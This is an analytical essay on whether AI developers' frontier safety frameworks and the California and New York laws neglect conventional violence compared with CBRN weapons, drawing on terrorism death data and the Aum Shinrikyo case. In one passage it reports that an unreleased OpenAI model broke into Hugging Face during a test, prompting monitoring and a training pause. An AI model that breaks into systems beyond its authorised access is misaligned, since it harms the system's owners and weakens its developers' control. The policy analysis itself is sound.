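# Do frontier AI safety frameworks give too little weight to conventional violence compared with CBRN weapons?

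## The dispute and the terms it depends on

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what safeguards those abilities require, and when it will hold a model back. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more later joined them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit model evaluator that first proposed the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

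Most of these documents concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. METR's list of the risks each framework covers includes biological weapons in some form for eleven of the twelve frameworks, and guns or bombs for none. Yet guns, bombs and other ordinary means cause nearly all deaths in terrorist attacks. Critics conclude that the companies are guarding against too narrow a set of dangers. Defenders reply that the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, and that past deaths are a poor guide to those.

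### The terms

CBRN weapons cause harm through a toxic chemical, a pathogen or biological toxin, radioactive material or a nuclear explosion. Sarin, a nerve agent, is a chemical weapon, and a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, is a radiological one. Conventional violence covers attacks that use explosives, firearms, vehicles, fire, blades, drones or missiles without any CBRN material. Driving a van into a crowd is conventional violence, and so is dropping a grenade from a hobby drone. If the same drone were used to release sarin, it would be a CBRN attack.

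High-yield explosives are hard to classify. A truck bomb is conventional in material and kills by blast and debris, but its scale is closer to that of CBRN weapons because a single device can bring down a building. The expertise also overlaps, since a dirty bomb usually relies on an ordinary explosive to scatter its contents. For such reasons, some specialists add explosives to the category and call it CBRNE. Anthropic grouped the dangers in a similar way when it advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives". According to Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, the person hired will design tests of what Claude can do in explosives synthesis as well as chemical weapons, and must know how dirty bombs work. Including explosives matters a good deal to the dispute because bombs account for a large share of terrorism's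 victims. If every framework covered CBRNE, the remaining gap would be mainly guns, vehicles, fire and knives.

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. If a chatbot repeats bomb-making instructions that the user could have found in ten minutes with a web search, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. The uplift may be large if the chatbot helps a biology graduate overcome a laboratory failure that would otherwise have ended an attempt to make a biological weapon.

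Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline, meaning the rate of attacks or deaths to expect without AI assistance. If a country would average ten bombings a year without AI, only bombings beyond those ten can be attributed to AI. The companies define their baselines by the tools available instead of by deaths, and they choose different years. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give therefore counts as uplift under OpenAI's wording but not under Anthropic's.

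A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets one at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its safeguards at that level include classifiers (automatic filters that screen for dangerous exchanges) and security measures against theft of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. Because frameworks tie safeguards and release decisions to thresholds, a company has no formal reason under its framework to delay a model over a danger that has no threshold.

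Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose conventional attacks would kill 10,000 people a year without AI, and AI raises the toll by 1 percent, or 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people and, without AI, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any given year. Its expected harm is 100 deaths a year, and if AI doubles the chance, it adds another 100. AI adds the same expected harm in both cases, even though the baseline for conventional attacks is a hundred times as high. Google DeepMind's framework uses expected harm in its first CBRN threshold, which, in METR's excerpt, concerns uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a baseline without generative AI.

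### The case for a broader list

The complaint reached general readers in February 2026, when TIME published the essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, two specialists in weapons of mass destruction. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argued that AI companies and their advisers have focused on one scenario, a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, and have neglected most others.

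Hersman and Nelson both come from the field whose priorities they criticize. Hersman ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that works against weapons of mass destruction, until January 2025. She held a senior Pentagon post on the same subject from 2009 to 2015, according to GovAI's profile *Rebecca Hersman*, and is now a senior research scholar at GovAI, a research center on AI governance. Nelson worked as a public health doctor in Australia and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London organization concerned with extreme risks, then announced her appointment as its head of biosecurity policy. Neither thinks pandemics are a distraction. Their essay opens with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, who carried a dozen test tubes to a meeting with White House officials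 in 2023. The tubes held ingredients for a pandemic agent, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

Hersman and Nelson object to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" model partly because of who it assumes will attack. They write that concentrating on individuals leaves states and organized terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This criticism only partly fits the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and Meta's framework, in METR's excerpts, covers attackers ranging from small cells of low-skilled people to groups with extensive resources. The criticism may apply better to the research and testing around the frameworks, but Hersman and Nelson do not count studies or tests to show this.

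Hersman and Nelson make a stronger case about what the tests measure. Making an improvised explosive, a chemical weapon or a biological agent that does not spread from person to person involves different technical steps from making a transmissible virus. A model's score on virology questions is therefore weak evidence of whether it could help someone produce sarin, and a company needs a separate test to find out. They add that some companies publish results on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could aid a chemical or explosive attack. Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, made nearly the same criticism two months later and included radiological devices. Neither piece establishes that the companies skip such tests, and Anthropic's job listing suggests that at least one of them was preparing to do more. Sofi questions whether anyone outside the companies will see the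 results.

Although separate tests are needed, which ones are worth running depends on how much harm each weapon can do and how much a model helps. The essay gives no casualty figures or estimates of uplift. Hersman and Nelson say only that the "lesser" threats could still kill many people, and that safety work should address "more probable" attacks alongside apocalyptic ones.

A further argument is that small plots can warn of larger ones. Hersman and Nelson suggest that someone who explores AI's usefulness for a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one, and may also be learning to evade export controls. A safety system that reacts only to catastrophic threats would miss these early signs. If they are right, even someone who cares only about pandemics should want queries about explosives to be monitored. But Hersman and Nelson describe no case of such a progression.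 The argument also works only if future biological attackers fairly often ask about explosives first, and if they can be distinguished from everyone else who asks, from mining students to novelists. It is a reason to monitor users and share the findings with governments. Whether a model's skill with explosives should delay its release is a separate question.

The essay's choice of weapons limits what it can prove about conventional violence. It contrasts pandemic viruses with three other weapon types, but two of these, chemical weapons and non-transmissible biological agents, already belong to CBRN. The third, explosives, is the only conventional weapon it discusses, and it does not mention guns, vehicles or knives. Hersman and Nelson also credit the companies with public commitments across the whole "CBRNe" range, but METR's list of what the published frameworks cover does not include explosives.

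Hersman's later proposal, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), has a narrower focus. It called for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where the US government and AI companies could exchange classified information about misuse. The center would give priority to CBRN and begin with biological risks because, Hersman argues, there is relative agreement that these are coming. The plan does not include explosives. A new institution has to start somewhere, so the proposal does not retract the TIME essay, but it shows that even a critic of the emphasis on biology would start with it.

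### The case for the present scope

Defenders of the present scope argue that frameworks are for harms a society might not be able to absorb. A society can absorb a bombing or a mass shooting, because hospitals treat the wounded, the police pursue the attacker, and government goes on. It might not absorb an engineered pandemic, which keeps spreading after the attacker has finished. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its research on societal impacts and to its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. OpenAI also acts against ordinary violence by other means. In October 2026 it tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement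 in the third quarter of that year, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). On this view, conventional violence already gets attention where companies can best deal with it, and adding it to the frameworks would draw scarce staff away from dangers that nothing else covers.

This counters the suggestion that companies ignore ordinary violence. But usage rules and police referrals deal with people who already have access to a model, while a capability threshold can delay the model's release, so the two kinds of policy are not interchangeable. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the usage rules work. Rijo pointed out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200 referrals, so a reader cannot tell whether the number is high or low. The company plans to start publishing regular safety reports in 2027.

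### Three meanings of "underweight"

People who say that frameworks underweight conventional violence may mean only that the documents do not name it, set a threshold for it or require a test for it, which anyone can check by reading them. Such an omission is not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic states that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", and however many people a danger killed, it would not belong in such a document if AI added nothing to it.

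Others mean that conventional violence carries more expected harm than the risks the frameworks include. People who cite figures for deaths from terrorism usually do so to support this claim, but the figures are less directly relevant than they seem because they measure baseline harm. A developer's decisions can affect only the harm that its models add or that its safeguards could remove, and the invented figures above show that this can differ greatly from the baseline. The comparison also requires a probability for attacks that have never happened, which casualty records can't provide.

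The claim that matters most in practice is that extra effort on conventional violence would save more lives than the same effort on CBRN. This can be false even if conventional attacks carry the greater expected harm, because blocking a chatbot's answer about explosives saves nobody if the attacker finds the same answer with a search engine. Even if pandemics carry the greater expected harm, a company that already has fifty people working on biological misuse and nobody on explosives might prevent more deaths by assigning its next recruit to explosives. Hersman and Nelson's call for a "fundamental rebalancing" depends on a judgment about what additional work would achieve, which they don't estimate in their essay.

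## How frameworks decide which weapons count

A weapon has to pass four tests before a frontier safety framework calls for stronger safeguards against it. An attack must be able to cause at least the smallest harm that the developer treats as catastrophic, known as the severity floor. The weapon must belong to a type on the developer's list. AI must help attackers do more than they already could, and a model must be capable enough to cross a threshold. Conventional violence fails different tests in different frameworks. Some tests exclude bombs and guns by definition, while others depend on facts, such as how much a model helps a bomb-maker, so new evidence could change the result.

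### The severity floor

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 15, 2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Very few conventional attacks come close to this threshold, but it does not rule them out altogether. The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people without any CBRN material. The definition also does not say that all the casualties must come from one event. Read literally, it could cover a long series of bombings that together killed thousands.

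OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This is a reason to rank risks by size, but it applies equally to a small chemical attack and a small bombing, so it does not explain why OpenAI tracks chemical weapons and not explosives.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 8, 2026, gives no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk." It uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. For novel weapons, it adds the standard of potential for events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The disease killed millions of people, far more than any truck bomb has.

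But a strict reading of Anthropic's floor would also exclude most chemical weapons. A small group that released a known nerve agent in a crowded station might kill hundreds, but it would hardly destabilize global systems. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold still covers chemical weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The company may have in mind chemical attacks far larger than any that terrorists have carried out. Or it may treat chemical and biological weapons as one category whose severity comes mostly from pathogens. In that case, explosives are missing partly because people don't usually group them with biological weapons.

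OpenAI openly groups biological and chemical threats in one category. In a footnote, it says it will prioritize biological tests, because biological threats have the higher potential severity, and use the results as indicators for the whole category. It promises safeguards against both. Hersman and Nelson's complaint that skill in virology is weak evidence of skill with sarin therefore applies to OpenAI's written policy.

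Legislators chose much lower floors. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, sets its floor at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes the wording in its entry *California SB 53* (2025). An earlier draft set the floor at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same floor as the final SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

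A bomb can reach a floor of 50 people killed or seriously injured. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. But the words "single incident" affect conventional violence more than pandemics, because the toll of conventional violence builds up over many attacks. If a model helped with twenty bombings that each had ten victims, none would reach the floor, despite 200 victims in all.

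A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, is meant to meet the requirements of California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It has a lower floor, and the risks it addresses include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. Its categories are cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Explosives are still missing, which suggests that the high floor was not what kept them out of OpenAI's frameworks.

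### The list of weapon types

"CBRN" overstates what the main policies of Anthropic and OpenAI cover. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds concern only chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, added a since-dropped threshold for helping moderately resourced state programs develop CBRN weapons, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "research categories", which it studies but has not set thresholds for.

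OpenAI explained that move by writing that the basics of nuclear weapon design are public, but the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, and builders face physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. Nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These reasons apply poorly to explosives. Much of the chemistry is published, people have built large bombs from materials on general sale, and an AI company could hire an explosives engineer to design its tests. OpenAI's reasons for setting nuclear weapons aside therefore do not justify leaving out explosives, which lack even the research category that nuclear weapons have.

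OpenAI's handling of persuasion is a closer parallel. In the same revision, the company dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the definition of severe harm and because many of its problems called for solutions "at a systemic or societal level". A defender of the present scope could make a similar argument about shootings, which depend heavily on gun laws and policing. Yet about a year later OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, though it called its approach "exploratory" and still preferred to address the problem by monitoring models after release. OpenAI probably brought the topic back because the EU Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the new document serves as the company's public summary for the Code.

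Anthropic's lists also vary with their purpose. The framework it published to comply with SB 53 covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, along with cyber offense, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its June 2026 proposal for regulation listed four categories of catastrophic risk, and the only weapons among them were biological, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its Usage Policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development*, bans the development of high-yield explosives in the same clause as CBRN weapons. Anthropic thus treats high-yield explosives as comparable to CBRN weapons in its rules for users, but not in the thresholds it sets for its models.

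One threshold in Anthropic's main policy, for automated research, could cover conventional arms. It applies to AI that could replace or greatly accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example, without limiting it to CBRN. The wording could cover a model that designed new missiles for a state, but not one that helped a bomber build a device from a known design. For this threshold, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to speed up every other threat.

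| Document | Weapon types | Severity floor | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No number; existential threats and global destabilization as examples | No threshold |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological for research only | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No category |
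| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | CBRN | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | No category |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0, as compared by METR | CBRN | "Severe scale", no number | Not listed |
| California, SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Not named |
| New York, RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | CBRN | Same as California | Not named |
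| EU Code of Practice | CBRN | No number of deaths | Not named |

Other large developers made similar choices. METR's comparison lists neither guns nor bombs for Meta, Amazon or xAI. This agreement counts for less as evidence because the companies did not reach their lists independently. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's. OpenAI also takes feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. If one early document left out explosives without much thought, the others could easily have repeated the omission.

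### Whether AI adds something new

OpenAI sets five criteria for the risks it tracks. There must be a plausible causal path from frontier AI to the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must reach the severity floor. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that attackers without frontier AI could not achieve it using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

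A truck bomb meets several of these criteria. There is a causal path, since a model might help a novice correct mistakes that would otherwise ruin the plot. The risk also looks measurable, since Anthropic advertised for someone to design tests of explosives synthesis. The harm is immediate, which satisfies OpenAI's criterion because it accepts immediate harms as well as irreparable ones. This undercuts a common defense of the present scope, that a society can recover from a bombing but perhaps not from a pandemic.

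Bombs are less likely to meet the net-new criterion, because McVeigh and many others built theirs without AI. But OpenAI judges novelty by the scale of the attack, the kind of attacker and the cost, as well as by the outcome. If AI let an untrained person build a bomb that had previously required an experienced bomb-maker, the result would count as new. Known biological agents count on the same basis, since OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices who could make known biological or chemical threats with a model's help, even though experts could make them without it. The criterion itself therefore does not favor biology over explosives. Whether a weapon meets it depends on the evidence about how far novices can get without AI.

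It is much harder for a conventional attack to satisfy both the severity floor and the net-new criterion than to satisfy either alone. The bombings that AI might help a novice carry out would typically kill tens or hundreds of people, while OpenAI's floor is in the thousands. Conventional attacks on the scale of September 11 take money, planners and several trained people, and al-Qaeda carried out that attack without AI. A conventional attack would satisfy both criteria only if AI let a few people do the work of such an organization, for instance by coordinating a very large drone attack. OpenAI has no category for that possibility and does not explain why.

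OpenAI's framework can treat an increase in familiar kinds of cyberattack as a severe risk. Its High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks in hacking, partly because they could increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks". By the same reasoning, an increase in familiar kinds of bombing could count too. The best reply is that software can be copied with almost no effort, whereas every bomb needs materials, a place to build it and someone willing to plant it. That is a good reason to expect AI to multiply hacking faster than bombing. It would be a weaker reason if cheap drones and automated planning removed some of those physical limits.

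Anthropic's thresholds also depend on how much help a model gives an attacker. For novel weapons, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This threshold would rarely apply to conventional attacks, because bombers and gunmen have seldom needed such expertise. The lower threshold, which covers help to people with basic technical training, would be easier to adapt because a company could test for the same kind of help with explosives. The only obstacle is the requirement that the damage be catastrophic.

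### What a threshold sets in motion

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. At the Critical level, which covers dangers with no ready precedent, it also needs them during development. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, the company has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

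On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Shortly before, another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI's current framework would not have required any of these steps if the company had found that Astra was unusually good at designing bombs, though it could still have chosen to take them.

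In the same announcement, on August 18, OpenAI began revising the framework, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the old text dated from December 2023 and that the company no longer thought it fit the systems it was building. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security. The announcement does not mention adding or removing any type of weapon.

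OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds in the meantime and applied the Critical threshold to Astra on September 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage, from sealed test environments during research to blocking and monitoring after release. Both the breach and the Astra finding concerned what models can do to computer systems, so the revised framework will probably cover the models' own conduct in more detail. Neither gave OpenAI a particular reason to reconsider its list of weapons.

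### Advice to a bomber under the new laws

Suppose someone with no training in explosives spends weeks planning a truck bomb with a chatbot's help, and the bomb kills 100 people. That toll is about twice the minimum in California's SB 53. But the law, as AGORA reproduces it, also requires the model to have given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, committed certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

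The clause on expert assistance does not apply, because an ordinary explosive is not a CBRN weapon. The clause might have covered the same advice if the bomber had packed radioactive material around the charge. Legislators could have used the broader term "weapon of mass destruction", which federal criminal law defines to include bombs. A jury convicted McVeigh of using such a weapon.

The clause on oversight supports a slightly stronger argument. It applies when a model, without human supervision or intervention, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. In California, a person who knowingly helps a killer can be convicted of murder, so a lawyer might argue that a chatbot's advice to the bomber was also murder and that no human supervised it. This argument is still weak, because the bomber asked the questions, judged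 the answers and carried out the attack, which makes it hard to say that the model acted without human intervention. Legislators would also have had little need for a separate clause on expert help with CBRN weapons if advice alone were enough.

That leaves evasion of control. A user who tricks a chatbot into answering has defeated the developer's safeguards, but the model has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. On the most natural reading, the bombing falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Evidence about uplift or casualties could not change this, because the list of weapons is part of the definition, but explosives could qualify under OpenAI's criteria if the evidence were strong enough.

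SB 53 does cover some conventional violence. If an AI agent flew armed drones into a crowd without human supervision and killed 60 people, the clause on oversight would apply whatever the drones carried. The law thus covers conventional attacks that AI carries out, but not those where it only gives advice. New York's definition works the same way. According to Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final act also requires that evasion happen in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which makes the evasion clause even less likely to cover a chatbot's advice.

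The EU Code is more open because it requires developers to consider other systemic risks besides the four it names, which are the same four as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. An example framework by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, accordingly leaves room for additional risks. A developer that found strong evidence of uplift for people planning bombings could add explosives to its framework without an amendment to the Code.

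Both American laws exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI system the laws regulate. The public availability of bomb instructions is one possible reason to leave explosives off the laws' lists of weapons, but this exclusion already deals with it. The current lists leave out both a chatbot that repeats a published bomb manual and one that diagnoses a particular bomber's mistakes. If legislators added explosives, the first would still fall outside the laws, but the second might fall within them because of what the model contributed.

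The omission also affects what governments will learn. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but only as the laws define that risk, so the imagined bombing would not normally require a report. However, if someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a death or injury results, the developer must report it whatever the weapon and however few the victims. California will begin publishing anonymized summaries of incidents in 2027, and New York in 2028. The summaries will omit most bombings planned with a chatbot's advice, so legislators will need other evidence that their list is too short.

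According to AGORA's copy of California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of new evidence. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the list of weapons.

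## Deaths by type of weapon in the terrorism record

Most figures for how many people terrorists kill with each type of weapon come from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research center at the University of Maryland, compiles the database from news reports and other public sources. It lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970.

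### How the database counts attacks and weapons

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines a terrorist attack as the use or threat of illegal force by a non-state actor to achieve a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. The attack must be intentional and involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and damage to property counts as violence. It must also meet two of three conditions: the attackers have such a goal (profit alone doesn't count), they want to send a message to people beyond the immediate victims, or they act outside the laws of war.

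The record also counts an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", meaning on their way to the target. It therefore includes a planted bomb that fails to explode, but not a bomb workshop raided by police.

START's coders can list up to four weapons for each attack, using 13 categories. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons each have their own category, as do explosives, firearms, incendiary weapons, vehicles and melee weapons such as knives. The vehicle category covers trucks driven into crowds but not truck bombs, which count as explosives. If a bomb spreads a toxic chemical, the coders class the weapon as chemical, even if the blast kills more people than the chemical does.

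The database omits 1993 because an earlier owner's files for that year went missing and START found sources for only about 15 percent of the estimated attacks. START also warns against reading too much into trends, because collection methods changed several times. For example, part of the sharp rise in recorded attacks in 2012 came from better search tools. Coverage is still thin where reliable reporting is scarce.

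### Explosives and firearms

*Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) analyzes 168,003 attacks in the database from 1970 to 2019, excluding ambiguous cases. The attacks killed 339,435 people and injured 496,225. Attackers used explosives in 49 percent of the attacks and firearms in 27 percent. Together, explosives and firearms account for about 75 percent of attacks and 67 percent of deaths (roughly 228,000). Attackers used CBRN weapons in about 0.2 percent of attacks.

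The deaths average about 6,800 a year over 50 years, or closer to 6,900 without the missing year of 1993. According to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths*, the tolls include attackers who died, so they overstate the number of victims. But 9,077 of the attacks have no known death toll and add nothing to the total.

Half of the same 168,003 attacks killed nobody, and another 40 percent killed between one and ten people, according to *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021). Only 554 attacks, about 11 a year, killed more than 50 people, the number in California's severity floor.

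Regional figures differ from the worldwide ones. Robert Tessler, a surgeon at the University of Washington, and colleagues studied 2,817 attacks in the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand between 2002 and 2016. UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks* reports that attackers used firearms in 9.2 percent of the attacks, but that those attacks accounted for 566 of the 1,031 deaths, or 55 percent. That is about 2.2 deaths for each attack with a firearm and 0.2 for each attack without one. Attackers used explosives in 49 percent of the attacks and incendiary devices in 36 percent.

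In the United States between 1970 and 2014, 40 percent of terrorist attacks with firearms were lethal, compared with 4 percent of other terrorist attacks, according to START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal than other types*. One reason for the difference is that arsonists and bombers often aim only at property, while people who bring guns usually mean to kill. A gun is therefore not necessarily deadlier than a bomb when the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible.

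Still, the Western figures matter for proposals to widen the frameworks. Some specialists add explosives to CBRN, and doing the same in the frameworks would cover the most common weapon worldwide, but not the weapon that causes most terrorism deaths in the countries where the leading American AI companies have many of their users.

### Chemical and biological attacks

In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (2021), Tin, Granholm and colleagues found 390 CBRN attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2018. The attacks killed 930 people, about 0.3 percent of all terrorism deaths. Chemical weapons caused 921 of those deaths and biological weapons nine. The twelve radiological attacks killed nobody, and there were no nuclear attacks.

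START keeps separate data on CBRN incidents, which include plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks. One collection, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), lists about 400 chemical incidents with an ideological motive from 1990 to 2020. About half of them led to the use of a chemical, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 965 deaths from chemical agents and 19 from biological ones, based on START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event database, which covers the same years. The two collections list nearly the same number of incidents for many chemicals, including 47 for hydrogen cyanide and 20 for sarin in both, so they probably share most of their data and shouldn't count as independent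 evidence.

| Data | Years | Attacks or incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTD, all weapons | 1970–2019 | 168,003 | 339,435 |
| GTD, explosives and firearms | 1970–2019 | About 127,000 | About 228,000 |
| GTD, chemical | 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 |
| GTD, biological | 1970–2018 | 31 | 9 |
| START's CBRN event database, chemical | 1990–2020 | 434 | 965 |
| START's CBRN event database, biological | 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 |

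CBRN terrorism has killed roughly 20 to 30 people a year, whichever database one uses. Chemicals caused almost all of these deaths, while biological terrorism has killed fewer than one person a year on average.

Even the chemical figure probably somewhat overstates the deaths caused by the chemicals themselves. Insurgents in Iraq carried out 15 chlorine attacks in 2006 and 2007, some with truck bombs, and killed 115 people, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. Blast and debris probably killed many of them, but under START's rule a bomb that spreads chlorine is a chemical weapon. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma et al., 2025) found that attackers had used explosive devices to spread the chemical in about a fifth of the GTD's chemical incidents.

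The pattern for injuries is different from that for deaths. The 390 CBRN attacks injured 14,167 people, about 36 per attack, compared with an average of about three for terrorist attacks in general. But a few cases account for much of this total. A single attack in Tokyo injured 5,500 people. Most of the 806 people injured in biological attacks were probably victims of the 1984 poisoning of salad bars in Oregon, in which followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh used salmonella to make 751 people ill, none of whom died.

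Terrorists may have used these weapons so rarely because they are hard to make or because most terrorists don't want them, and the two explanations have different consequences for AI policy. The National Academies list several reasons for not wanting them, including fear of poisoning oneself, fear of reprisals, the loss of supporters who find such weapons immoral, and the fact that guns and bombs already serve most terrorists' aims. The same study found that most of those who did plan a chemical attack managed to obtain an agent and make some kind of weapon. Lack of motive may therefore have mattered more than lack of knowledge for crude chemical weapons. Making a chemical weapon that kills hundreds of people is much harder, as the best-funded attempt showed.

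### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of members and assets that some estimates put at more than a billion dollars. It recruited scientists and built a factory designed to make sarin by the tonne. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. POICN links the group to 28 chemical incidents, 16 of which involved actual use.

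Aum Shinrikyo's two main sarin attacks killed about twenty people. In June 1994, members released the gas from a truck in Matsumoto and killed eight. On March 20, 1995, five members boarded Tokyo subway trains with plastic bags of liquid sarin, punctured them with sharpened umbrella tips, and fled. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured about 5,500, most of them mildly. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* attributes the large number of injuries to the subway's confined spaces and poor ventilation.

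The death toll was low for a nerve agent attack on crowded trains, partly because the cult had to hurry. It had destroyed much of its stock that January, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of its sites. When members learned of a coming police raid, the chemists made a new batch within days, and it was only about 30 percent pure. The attackers also released the sarin from punctured bags, where it evaporated slowly, so most passengers inhaled far less than they would have from a spray.

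Aum tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax several times in the early 1990s without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain, used in animals, that is harmless to people.

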